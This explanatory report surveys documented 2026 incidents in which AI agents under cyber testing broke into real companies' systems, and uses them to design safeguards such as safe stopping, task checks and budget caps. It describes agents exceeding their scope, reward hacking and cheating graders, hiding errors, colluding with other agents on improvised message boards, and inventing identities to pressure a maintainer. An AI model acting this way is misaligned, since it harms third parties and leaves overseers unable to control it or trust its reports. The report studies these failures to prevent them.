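# Using documented rogue AI incidents to design loss-of-control safeguards

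## What counts as a rogue AI incident, and the main cases

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or use the web. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets its task and limits, and its scope is the set of systems and actions the operator has approved for that task. A rogue AI incident is a documented event in which an agent acted, or tried to act, outside its scope. The term does not imply that the agent is malicious or conscious.

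Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed incidents in which AI agents broke into outsiders' computer systems or tried to. The known harm was mostly modest. The incidents matter to safeguard designers because earlier discussion of loss of control, when people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, had to rely heavily on laboratory experiments and hypothetical scenarios.

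### Malfunctions, misuse and exceeding scope

Two other kinds of event are easy to confuse with a rogue incident. One is a plain malfunction. In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini chatbot reported that it kept producing statements such as "I am a failure" while attempting their tasks. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, a manager at Google DeepMind attributed this to a looping bug. The output was wrong and rather disturbing, but the chatbot had not accessed any system or taken any action that its operator had prohibited.

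The other is misuse, where a person wants the harm and uses an AI system to cause it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents did some of the work, including troubleshooting, without human control. Although they were highly autonomous and did real damage, they acted within their scope, since the attacker was their operator and theft was the task. In a rogue incident the agent may be just as capable, but its operator did not ask for the harm.

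Rogue incidents are harder to distinguish from malfunctions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the failures that might trigger a loss of control into misalignment and "pure malfunctions". Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue ends or use means that its developer or operator did not intend. Sorting events this way requires knowing why a system failed, and the explanation can change. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, treated the events as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because a faulty set-up had left the test environments connected to the internet. By September, after studying the same events for longer, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned.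 Under a definition based on scope, the classification would have been the same in both months.

One weakness of this definition is that operators do not always write down the scope. None of Anthropic's test prompts listed the systems in scope. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the agents had no specific instruction to refrain from social engineering (manipulating people to get access). These events still count as rogue incidents, because neither operator had approved an attack on a real company or a real volunteer, and neither had the authority to approve one. But the agents arguably broke no rule, so the events are weaker evidence about the model than a case in which an agent ignored a clearly stated limit.

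### The tests behind the cases

Most of the incidents began as security tests. Before releasing a model, a developer tests how well it could carry out a cyberattack to decide which protections it needs. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target system. Anthropic began with 40 of these challenges in February 2025 and has since added harder ones. AISI uses simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. The target is fictional, and the agent normally works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.

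Testers usually remove some protections before measuring what a model can do. Publicly released models come with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity, and a model that is repeatedly blocked will look less capable than it is. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran the tests in question without these filters. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it means safety depends more on the sandbox than it would in ordinary use, where there are several layers of protection.

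Accounts of these incidents also often mention reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the well-known example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race. A more recent OpenAI agent was asked to recreate a piece of software. It found a flaw in its testing interface, obtained the original, and submitted a copy.

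Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Investigators depend on it because it is the most direct record of why an agent did something, but it is incomplete. Anthropic cautions that models do not always write down everything they are thinking, and the company now regrets that in July it relied on what its models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

### The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face

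In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task requires the agent to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had cut the agents' sandboxes off from the internet but let agents install software through an internal package service. From 8 July agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. They then searched other companies' systems for help with their test questions.

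On 9 July, one agent took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. The main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dated the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July in its technical report. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Meanwhile, other agents had turned back towards OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

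Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July and published a full account on 26 August. This is one of the better-supported cases because Hugging Face reported the intrusion separately, the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, and the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of how the models had behaved.

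### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 runs from its own security tests. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and on 9 September it added a fourth, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models. All took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, the testing firm Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a connection was open by mistake. In each run, one agent worked alone for between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

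Anthropic is most troubled by an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, to get its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model obtained credentials from that system and used them to get into the company's database.

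The worst known damage came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. Anthropic reported in July that the model had extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic reported more serious damage, saying the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

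An internal research model caused the third incident. When it could not reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the system was real. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth, but its preliminary view is that it was no more severe than the others.

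### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 also had the most runs, 43 compared with 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that difference is far too small to explain the difference in actions.

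Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. Other activity included public notes offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used some of these notes.

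AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped, but they went out of scope in what they did online. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, although it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It published its account within weeks and says it intends to have METR review the case.

### The Google and Meta disclosures

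The Google case took place earlier than most of the others but came to light last. In May 2026, Irregular was running a capture-the-flag exercise with Gemini models in which the fictional target again had the same name as a real company. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they did. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they used basic techniques to get into three companies' systems and stopped once they identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that they reportedly retrieved no information.

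Google confirmed all this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had broken the story. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had known since the end of July but felt that the breaches did not call for public disclosure. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said this was because "the model acted appropriately". She also said that her team had contacted the companies affected. The models may well have stopped at the right moment, but this is still a rogue incident because they had already entered three companies' systems without permission.

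Meta's case is the least documented. On 5 August the company confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access, which it used to exploit a security vulnerability. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said it had changed the victim's internal systems. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but if the claim is right, Meta's model did more to its victim than Google's models did to any of theirs.

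| Case | When | Models | What the agents reached | Known harm | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Unreleased research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, an application on Modal, OpenAI's own research cluster | Private code and limited internal data taken | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic: software package | April–July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems, one security company's database | Credentials taken and used | Anthropic, 30 July |
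| Anthropic: mistaken company (four runs) | April–July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's systems and database | User data downloaded, records deleted | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic: wide scan | April–July 2026 | Internal research model | One company's application | Unauthorised access | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic: earliest case | January 2026 | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Unauthorised access | Anthropic, 9 September |
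| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | An open-source project and real people online | None found | AISI, summer 2026 |
| Google | May 2026 | Gemini | Three companies' systems | No information retrieved, by Google's account | *Wall Street Journal*, then Google, September |
| Meta | Before August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | One company's systems | Internal systems changed, by one unnamed source | The Information and Meta, August |

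### What the cases share and where they differ

In every case in the table, the agent had been told to attack something. The cases are therefore limited evidence about ordinary use, where people mostly ask agents to write code or do office work and the usual filters are on. The agents were also mostly trying to finish the job they had been given. Anthropic found no sign of other goals, and AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did because they were trying to solve the exercise, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible. OpenAI's case is a partial exception, because some of its agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to other agents.

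The agents got online in different ways. AISI had allowed internet access. In the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases, somebody had left a connection open by mistake. Irregular was the testing partner in all three, and an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind the Gemini incident and those at other labs, so these cases are not fully independent of one another. Only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to get online. They were also the only ones to act as a large group, sharing what they found on a message board they had improvised, whereas Anthropic's agents each worked alone.

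The models responded differently to evidence that a target was real. Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on, and Mythos 5 kept returning to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

Several other OpenAI cases arose outside security testing. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that on 5 September the company acknowledged its agents had been using wiki sites as message boards. On one German wiki, they had swapped tips on cheating in the evaluations they were undergoing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI classed this as misalignment rather than a security incident. Researchers soon found traces of agents on 12 more websites, and a second Fortune article (2026) noted that these agents, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face, had permission to use the web.

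Then, on 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six happened during the training and evaluation of unreleased models. They included misusing credentials, moving files online and hiding errors, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Hiding errors shows that misalignment is the wider category, since an agent that hides its mistakes is misaligned but may never have left its scope.

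### Degrees of loss of control

Whether any of these cases amounts to a loss of control depends on the definition, and the definitions collected by Stix and colleagues vary widely. A bill introduced by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would cover every case above. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, requires "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude them all.

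Their own proposal is to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They place an event on two axes: severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. Three degrees result:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage or suffering and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
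- **Strict loss of control** covers events of the greatest severity that are also permanent, such as human extinction.

They set the boundary between the first two degrees at the economic damage threshold for a national event in the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment. They regard all the boundaries as approximate.

On this scale, every case in the table is a deviation. The losses reported so far are stolen credentials, some private code and data, deleted records and cleanup costs, which fall far short of a national emergency. Persistence was also low, though it varied more between cases. The malicious package was online for an hour, and AISI had stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI's agents came closest to the next degree. They regained internet access within days of the company's attempt to shut them out, and their activity continued until 19 July,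 when staff began stopping the runs. This case is still a deviation because people could end the activity by switching off the tests.

However, the scale grades outcomes, and some of these could easily have been worse. AISI wrote that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack on its own, but usually continued it when the company re-ran the model from points in the same transcript. A low severity grade is weak evidence of what the same agent would do on a second attempt, or with a more valuable system within reach.

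## Tasks that cannot be completed and agents that do not stop

In several of these cases, an agent left its scope after working for hours on a task it could not finish. OpenAI names impossible tasks as one cause of the Hugging Face incident, along with its models' persistence and the messages they sent each other. AISI's faulty prompt had much the same effect as an impossible task. The most direct safeguard against this failure is safe stopping, where an agent ends its work or asks a human when it cannot do the task within scope.

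### How a stuck agent drifts out of scope

The drift begins in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a shortcut scores as well as honest work, and on a task the model cannot do honestly, only a shortcut scores at all.

OpenAI found examples of this when it reviewed the training of its internal research model. One agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice social media site, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, took full control of the machine it was working on, and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it runs so many that it struggles to ensure a model can solve each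 one in the intended way. It also can't penalise every shortcut, because people often want an agent to find unexpected efficiencies.

Most of the cheating OpenAI sees is simple, such as finding an answer on a public website. But during one of the training runs behind the research model, complex cheating became more common as training went on. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system and network settings, and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI thinks that rewarding this behaviour may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in July. This caution is appropriate because the evidence is a trend within a training run, which OpenAI found by looking back with the incident in mind. It does not include a comparison with a model that never received those rewards.

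Suppose an agent trained in this way meets a task with no solution. If success earns one point and both failure and giving up earn nothing, an action with a 1% chance of success is worth 0.01 points on average, which is better than giving up. This holds even for actions outside the task's scope, unless the score penalizes them. As the agent runs out of obvious approaches, more of the remaining options are ones its operator never had in mind, and a large budget gives it time to reach them. The agent does not have to reason this out, because training may have left it with a habit of persisting and trying unusual routes. OpenAI had specifically trained the research model for persistence.

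A training run on 8 May 2026 followed this pattern on a small scale. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet through the internal package service. It failed but left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it.

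The July test reproduced these conditions with far more agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for many days. One agent established that the software flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag, because the program threw away the relevant output. It then asked other agents for help in what became the first post on their main message board. Another agent recognised that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

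### A mistaken belief about grading

Many of these agents kept going after they could have finished. The public description of ExploitGym, which some agents read once they were online, says that the grader checks both whether the flag is correct and whether the agent used the intended flaw to get it. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to work out flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these for full marks, but instead they spent days trying to fake use of the intended flaws.

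This belief helps to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and they labeled 97 as interested in the grader. About 60% were mainly interested in the grader, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' runs. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions, but on either account the agents were trying to score well by unintended means.

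Telling the agents how the grader really worked would have been a poor fix. They would probably have submitted their flags and stopped sooner, which might have spared Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have recorded successes on tasks that nobody had solved. The more basic problem is that checking only for a flag gives no credit to an agent that correctly reports a task as impossible.

### How strong the link with unsolved tasks is

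ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, converts these figures into an incidence ratio, which compares how often something happens in two groups. Let D be the number of tasks that agents discussed. Then 0.93D of the 198 never-solved tasks came up on the board, and so did 0.07D of the other 700. Dividing the first proportion by the second removes D:

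(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If OpenAI rounded the 93% to the nearest whole number, the true ratio could be between about 44 and 51. The agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks, assuming they discussed all 198 never-solved ones.

This is a very large difference, but it doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the behaviour. An agent with a hard task tends to reason more and run for longer, which gives it more time to probe its sandbox and find the message board. OpenAI found that participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, from about zero at the three lowest of seven effort settings to about 7% at the highest, according to Bouke's reading of OpenAI's chart. The published totals do not show how much of the ratio would remain if every agent had worked for the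 same length of time.

Agents used the board to ask for help, so the board would over-represent tasks they needed help with, even if all agents were equally willing to break rules. The ratio also counts tasks rather than agents or attempts, so it does not measure how much more likely any one agent was to leave its scope.

"Never solved" and "impossible" also mean different things. METR reports ExploitGym's estimate that around 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, many more than the 198 that were never solved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's grader, which checked only the flag, counted some tasks as solved when an agent had found the flag by another route.

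A better test would give agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task, with the same budget. AISI's runs are a rough, accidental version of this test, since the faulty prompt affected only some of them. AISI believes that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but says this does not fully explain what happened. In some runs, the agent took unauthorised actions even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended, so repairing the prompt would not have prevented all such actions.

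### A model of stopping and escaping

Bouke's main contribution is a mathematical model of how these influences combine. It borrows from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long it takes for something to happen, such as a death or a machine failure. The model treats an agent's run as a series of attempts, up to a budget of K. On each attempt, if the run is still going, it can end in one of four ways, each with its own probability:

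- **Completion (s):** the agent finishes the task within scope.
- **Safe stopping (g):** the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a human, and does nothing more.
- **Escape (e):** the agent takes an action that has an effect outside its scope.
- **External termination (d):** a monitor or a person ends the run.

Statisticians call these competing hazards, because whichever happens first rules out the others. If none of them happens, the agent makes another attempt.

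The probability of escape is e = a·b, where a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope and b is the probability that such an attempt has an effect, which Bouke calls the boundary yield. If a and b are both 0.1, then e is 0.01, and halving either one halves e. Training and instructions mostly affect a, while sandboxes and permissions mostly affect b. The two probabilities are not fully independent, since an agent may make more attempts when they seem likely to work.

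A blocked attempt does not end the run in this model, which seems realistic. Bouke cites Permission Denied, a benchmark in which coding agents work under strict permissions. Agents met a blocked action in 33% of 2,051 trials and tended to carry on until they ran out of time or gave a wrong answer.

To find the total risk, let h be the probability that the run ends on a given attempt, in any of the four ways, so that h = s + g + e + d. The run reaches attempt t only if it has survived all the attempts before it, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1). Multiplying this by e gives the probability that the agent escapes on exactly that attempt. Adding up these probabilities from the first attempt to the last gives the cumulative probability of escape within the budget:

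F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

As the budget grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, and the probability of escape approaches e / h.

When a task is impossible and nobody is watching, s and d are both zero. The table shows the probability of escape in that case, with e at 0.01, for three agents that differ only in how readily they stop.

| Probability of safe stopping per attempt (g) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | No limit |
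|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10% |

With unlimited attempts, an agent that never stops is certain to escape eventually if e is above zero. Safe stopping makes a modest difference over ten attempts but a very large one over hundreds, so operators who need long runs benefit most from an agent that stops safely.

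The formula also gives the largest budget for a given level of risk. If an operator will accept a 10% chance of escape, the agent that never stops can have 10 attempts, and the agent with g = 0.01 can have 11. The agent with g = 0.09 needs no limit, because its risk never goes above 10%.

These results assume that the four probabilities stay the same from one attempt to the next, which is probably not true in real incidents. OpenAI's agents learned about their surroundings as they worked, which would tend to increase e over time. The tendency to stop can also weaken. Bouke reports that in HopRefusalBench, a test of agents that search for information, further searching overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of initially correct refusals. If e rises and g falls during a run, a long budget is more dangerous than the table suggests.

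Bouke also gives a general version of the formula in which the probabilities can change. Using it requires a record of what happened on every attempt, and none of the evaluations in Bouke's audit provides everything needed. The numbers in the table are therefore illustrations, not estimates for any real agent.

Another simplification is that the model ends at the first escape. Anthropic's research model would count only as an escape, even though it stopped by itself afterwards, which mattered a good deal to the company it had entered.

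### Checking tasks and limiting budgets

The most direct response to impossible tasks is to find them before giving them to an agent. AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that the intended way of completing them works. Even a basic check might have prevented OpenAI's failures in May, because the agents lacked files that their tasks depended on. An automated test could confirm before the run starts that the agent can access every file and link it needs.

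Impossible tasks are harder to identify in security tests because, as METR points out, it is not always easy to tell whether a software flaw allows an attack. This is how such tasks got into ExploitGym. Testers also want some tasks that no model has solved, since solving one reveals a new capability. But they can use past results to see which tasks those are. OpenAI identified the 198 never-solved tasks from its record of earlier attempts, but did so as part of its investigation, after the damage had occurred. A developer that checked beforehand could give such tasks smaller budgets and closer monitoring, or remove them from the longest runs.

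The evidence for these checks comes from OpenAI's figures and AISI's account of its faulty prompt. Neither organisation has compared otherwise similar runs with and without a check. Checks should reduce the number of incidents, but they cannot be the only protection, because some AISI agents overstepped on a solvable exercise.

Budget caps limit K, and OpenAI's data on reasoning effort are the best evidence for them. But caps can also hide some of what a model can do. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning than its public products allow because it wanted to measure its models' full capability, which a strict cap would have prevented.

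An experiment that Bouke discusses compared low and maximum reasoning effort over 840 runs and recorded no unauthorised tool call at either setting. The tasks were feasible and the software blocked the prohibited tools, so b was zero and no escape was possible. Agents did probe the rules more often at maximum effort. Despite the apparent conflict, the experiment is consistent with OpenAI's finding if more effort leads to more attempts and the barrier determines whether they have any effect. This is only Bouke's interpretation, but it suggests that caps are most valuable where barriers are doubtful.

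Even with a cap on each run, the total risk can also be high when there are many runs. If N agents work independently and each has probability F of escaping, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − F)^N. With a risk of 0.1% per agent, that probability is about 63% for 1,000 agents. OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so they were not independent and this formula does not give their risk. Still, an operator should set a budget for the whole test as well as for each agent.

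An agent can also act unsafely as its budget runs out, because it has less to lose from a gamble if it expects to be cut off soon. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents sought out agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks.

### Making it acceptable to stop

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents for any that considered alerting humans to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity by other agents. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to report and, METR found, did not look for one.

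ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, provides the best experimental evidence that giving a model a way out of an impossible task can reduce cheating. Its coding tasks come with tests that contradict the written specification. A model can pass the tests only by violating the specification, so the pass rate directly measures cheating. According to Bouke, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks in a version based on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. When the model could flag a task for a human instead, the figure fell to 9%.

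That is a large effect for a simple change, and because the experimenters changed the option themselves, it is better evidence of cause than OpenAI's incidence ratio. However, the result comes from one older model on one set of tasks, and cheating on a coding test is a much smaller transgression than attacking a company. The benchmark also did not record how often the model used the option. The drop is consistent with an increase in g, but the option may equally have made GPT-5 less inclined to cheat in the first place, which would be a fall in a. Either would be welcome, but a developer would need to know which it was to predict the effect on another agent. The model also still cheated on about 9% of tasks. Hiding the tests from the model reduced cheating to nearly zero, so removing the opportunity worked better than offering a way out.

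Any exit offered to an agent also has to work. The early Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's January incident could not abort its task because a set-up fault made its abort command do nothing. It tried to give up seven more times. In Bouke's terms, the agent had a clear disposition to stop, but g was zero because the software did not act on it. More training would not have fixed that. Testers can check for this fault by giving an agent an impossible task and confirming that the abort command ends the run. Someone also has to receive the requests, which is a lot of work when thousands of agents run at once. If many agents flag the same task, one person can withdraw it for all of them.

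Where agents have a way to stop a task, training can make them more willing to use it. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the cause directly, since an agent could earn some reward for giving up. But OpenAI announced the change in August without results, so the argument for it is still mostly theoretical.

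Models often fail to stop when they should. Bouke reports that in FeasiGen, a benchmark of 1,036 tasks that cannot be completed because a necessary tool is missing, nine models wrongly continued in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. The best of ten models in HopRefusalBench stopped correctly only 42.9% of the time.

But too much reward for stopping can make agents give up on tasks they could complete. Take a solvable task with s = 0.02, e = 0.01 and no external termination. An agent that never stops will complete the task in 67% of runs and escape in 33%. If training raises g to 0.09 on every task, escapes fall to 8%, but completions fall to 17%, and the agent gives up in the remaining 75% of runs. An agent should stop often on impossible tasks and rarely on solvable ones. AgentAbstain, another benchmark in Bouke's survey, tests for this by pairing tasks that an agent should do with versions that it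 should decline. Training probably needs similar pairs, because a model could otherwise earn easy rewards by declaring difficult tasks impossible.

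## Agents that misjudge or disregard what they are authorised to do

When an agent cannot finish its task, whether it leaves its scope depends partly on which systems it judges it may touch and on whether it acts on that judgement. The fullest study of how this goes wrong is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, which concentrates on the three incidents the company disclosed in July.

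### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic diagnosed two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. A reckless model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm. A model can have one problem without the other, and they need different safeguards. Better information should help a model that misreads its situation, but not one that would continue even if it understood the risk.

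Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, had reached the real internet by its 30th action and took about 1,850 more. Early on, it wrote that the package repository's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that publishing to the real repository would be an attack and not okay, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, it based this partly on the systems giving the year as 2026, which was correct. It never systematically tested whether the internet was simulated.

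After its assigned target shut down automatically at 24 hours, the internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet and that the machines near its target belonged to other contestants. It did not stop until about 600 actions later, when it recognised a real company's name.

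After about 1,800 actions against the right target, Opus 4.7 turned to the real company and wrote that the website was real. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. This was a mistake about permission, so more proof that the company existed would not have corrected it. The early Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake in January. It never described its surroundings as simulated or questioned whether it had permission to attack them.

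### What the models wrote and how they answered questions

Anthropic mainly read each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. It also tested whether Mythos 5 could have interpreted the evidence correctly by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real at only 1% of its actions during the incident. For the research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was debating whether the systems were real.

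The models were therefore able to recognise a real system, but something in the context changed how they interpreted it. Bias may not account for all of that change. The copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access, and an agent that had read it had some reason to suspect a simulation. But the prompt cannot easily explain why Mythos 5 thought that even the security scanners that installed its package were scripted actors in the exercise.

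Investigators can also interrupt a transcript, insert a question from a human, and see how the model answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect the real world. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

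A weakness of this method is that the answers depend on how the question is asked. Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover this. It may have known this all along and not applied it, or it may have agreed only because the question was pointed. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that operators would not read its answer, up from 13%.

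### What changed the models' behaviour

Resampling avoids relying on what a model reports about itself. Investigators return to a point in the transcript, edit the evidence, run the model again and see whether its actions change. These were Anthropic's main results:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No significant change in its actions |
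| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never used its original route to publish; looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope just before its next action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |
| Research model | None | Backed off within ten turns in 5.5% of runs |
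| Research model | Company details altered to look fictional | Never backed off |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Always backed off |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real company's site in about 69% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the site that access was not permitted | About 23%, almost all of it only reading |
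| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The results for Mythos 5 are the best evidence of recklessness. When it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the internet might be real in about 88% of runs with the added signs, compared with about 11% without them, yet it was no less likely to go ahead. It mostly stopped when the evidence was conclusive. But an agent that stops only when it is certain is dangerous, because a modest chance of attacking a real company should outweigh one point on a test.

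Evidence about what it was permitted to do greatly affected Opus 4.7's behaviour, while evidence about whether the situation was real had no effect. Making the company's website look more obviously real would therefore not have protected the company.

The research model's decision to stop now looks partly like luck. If each stretch of ten turns gave it an independent 5.5% chance of backing off, it would have needed about 120 more turns to reach an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The model stopped far more reliably when its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty. It then did so in every run within four turns of finding that its target had gone. From the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of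 runs.

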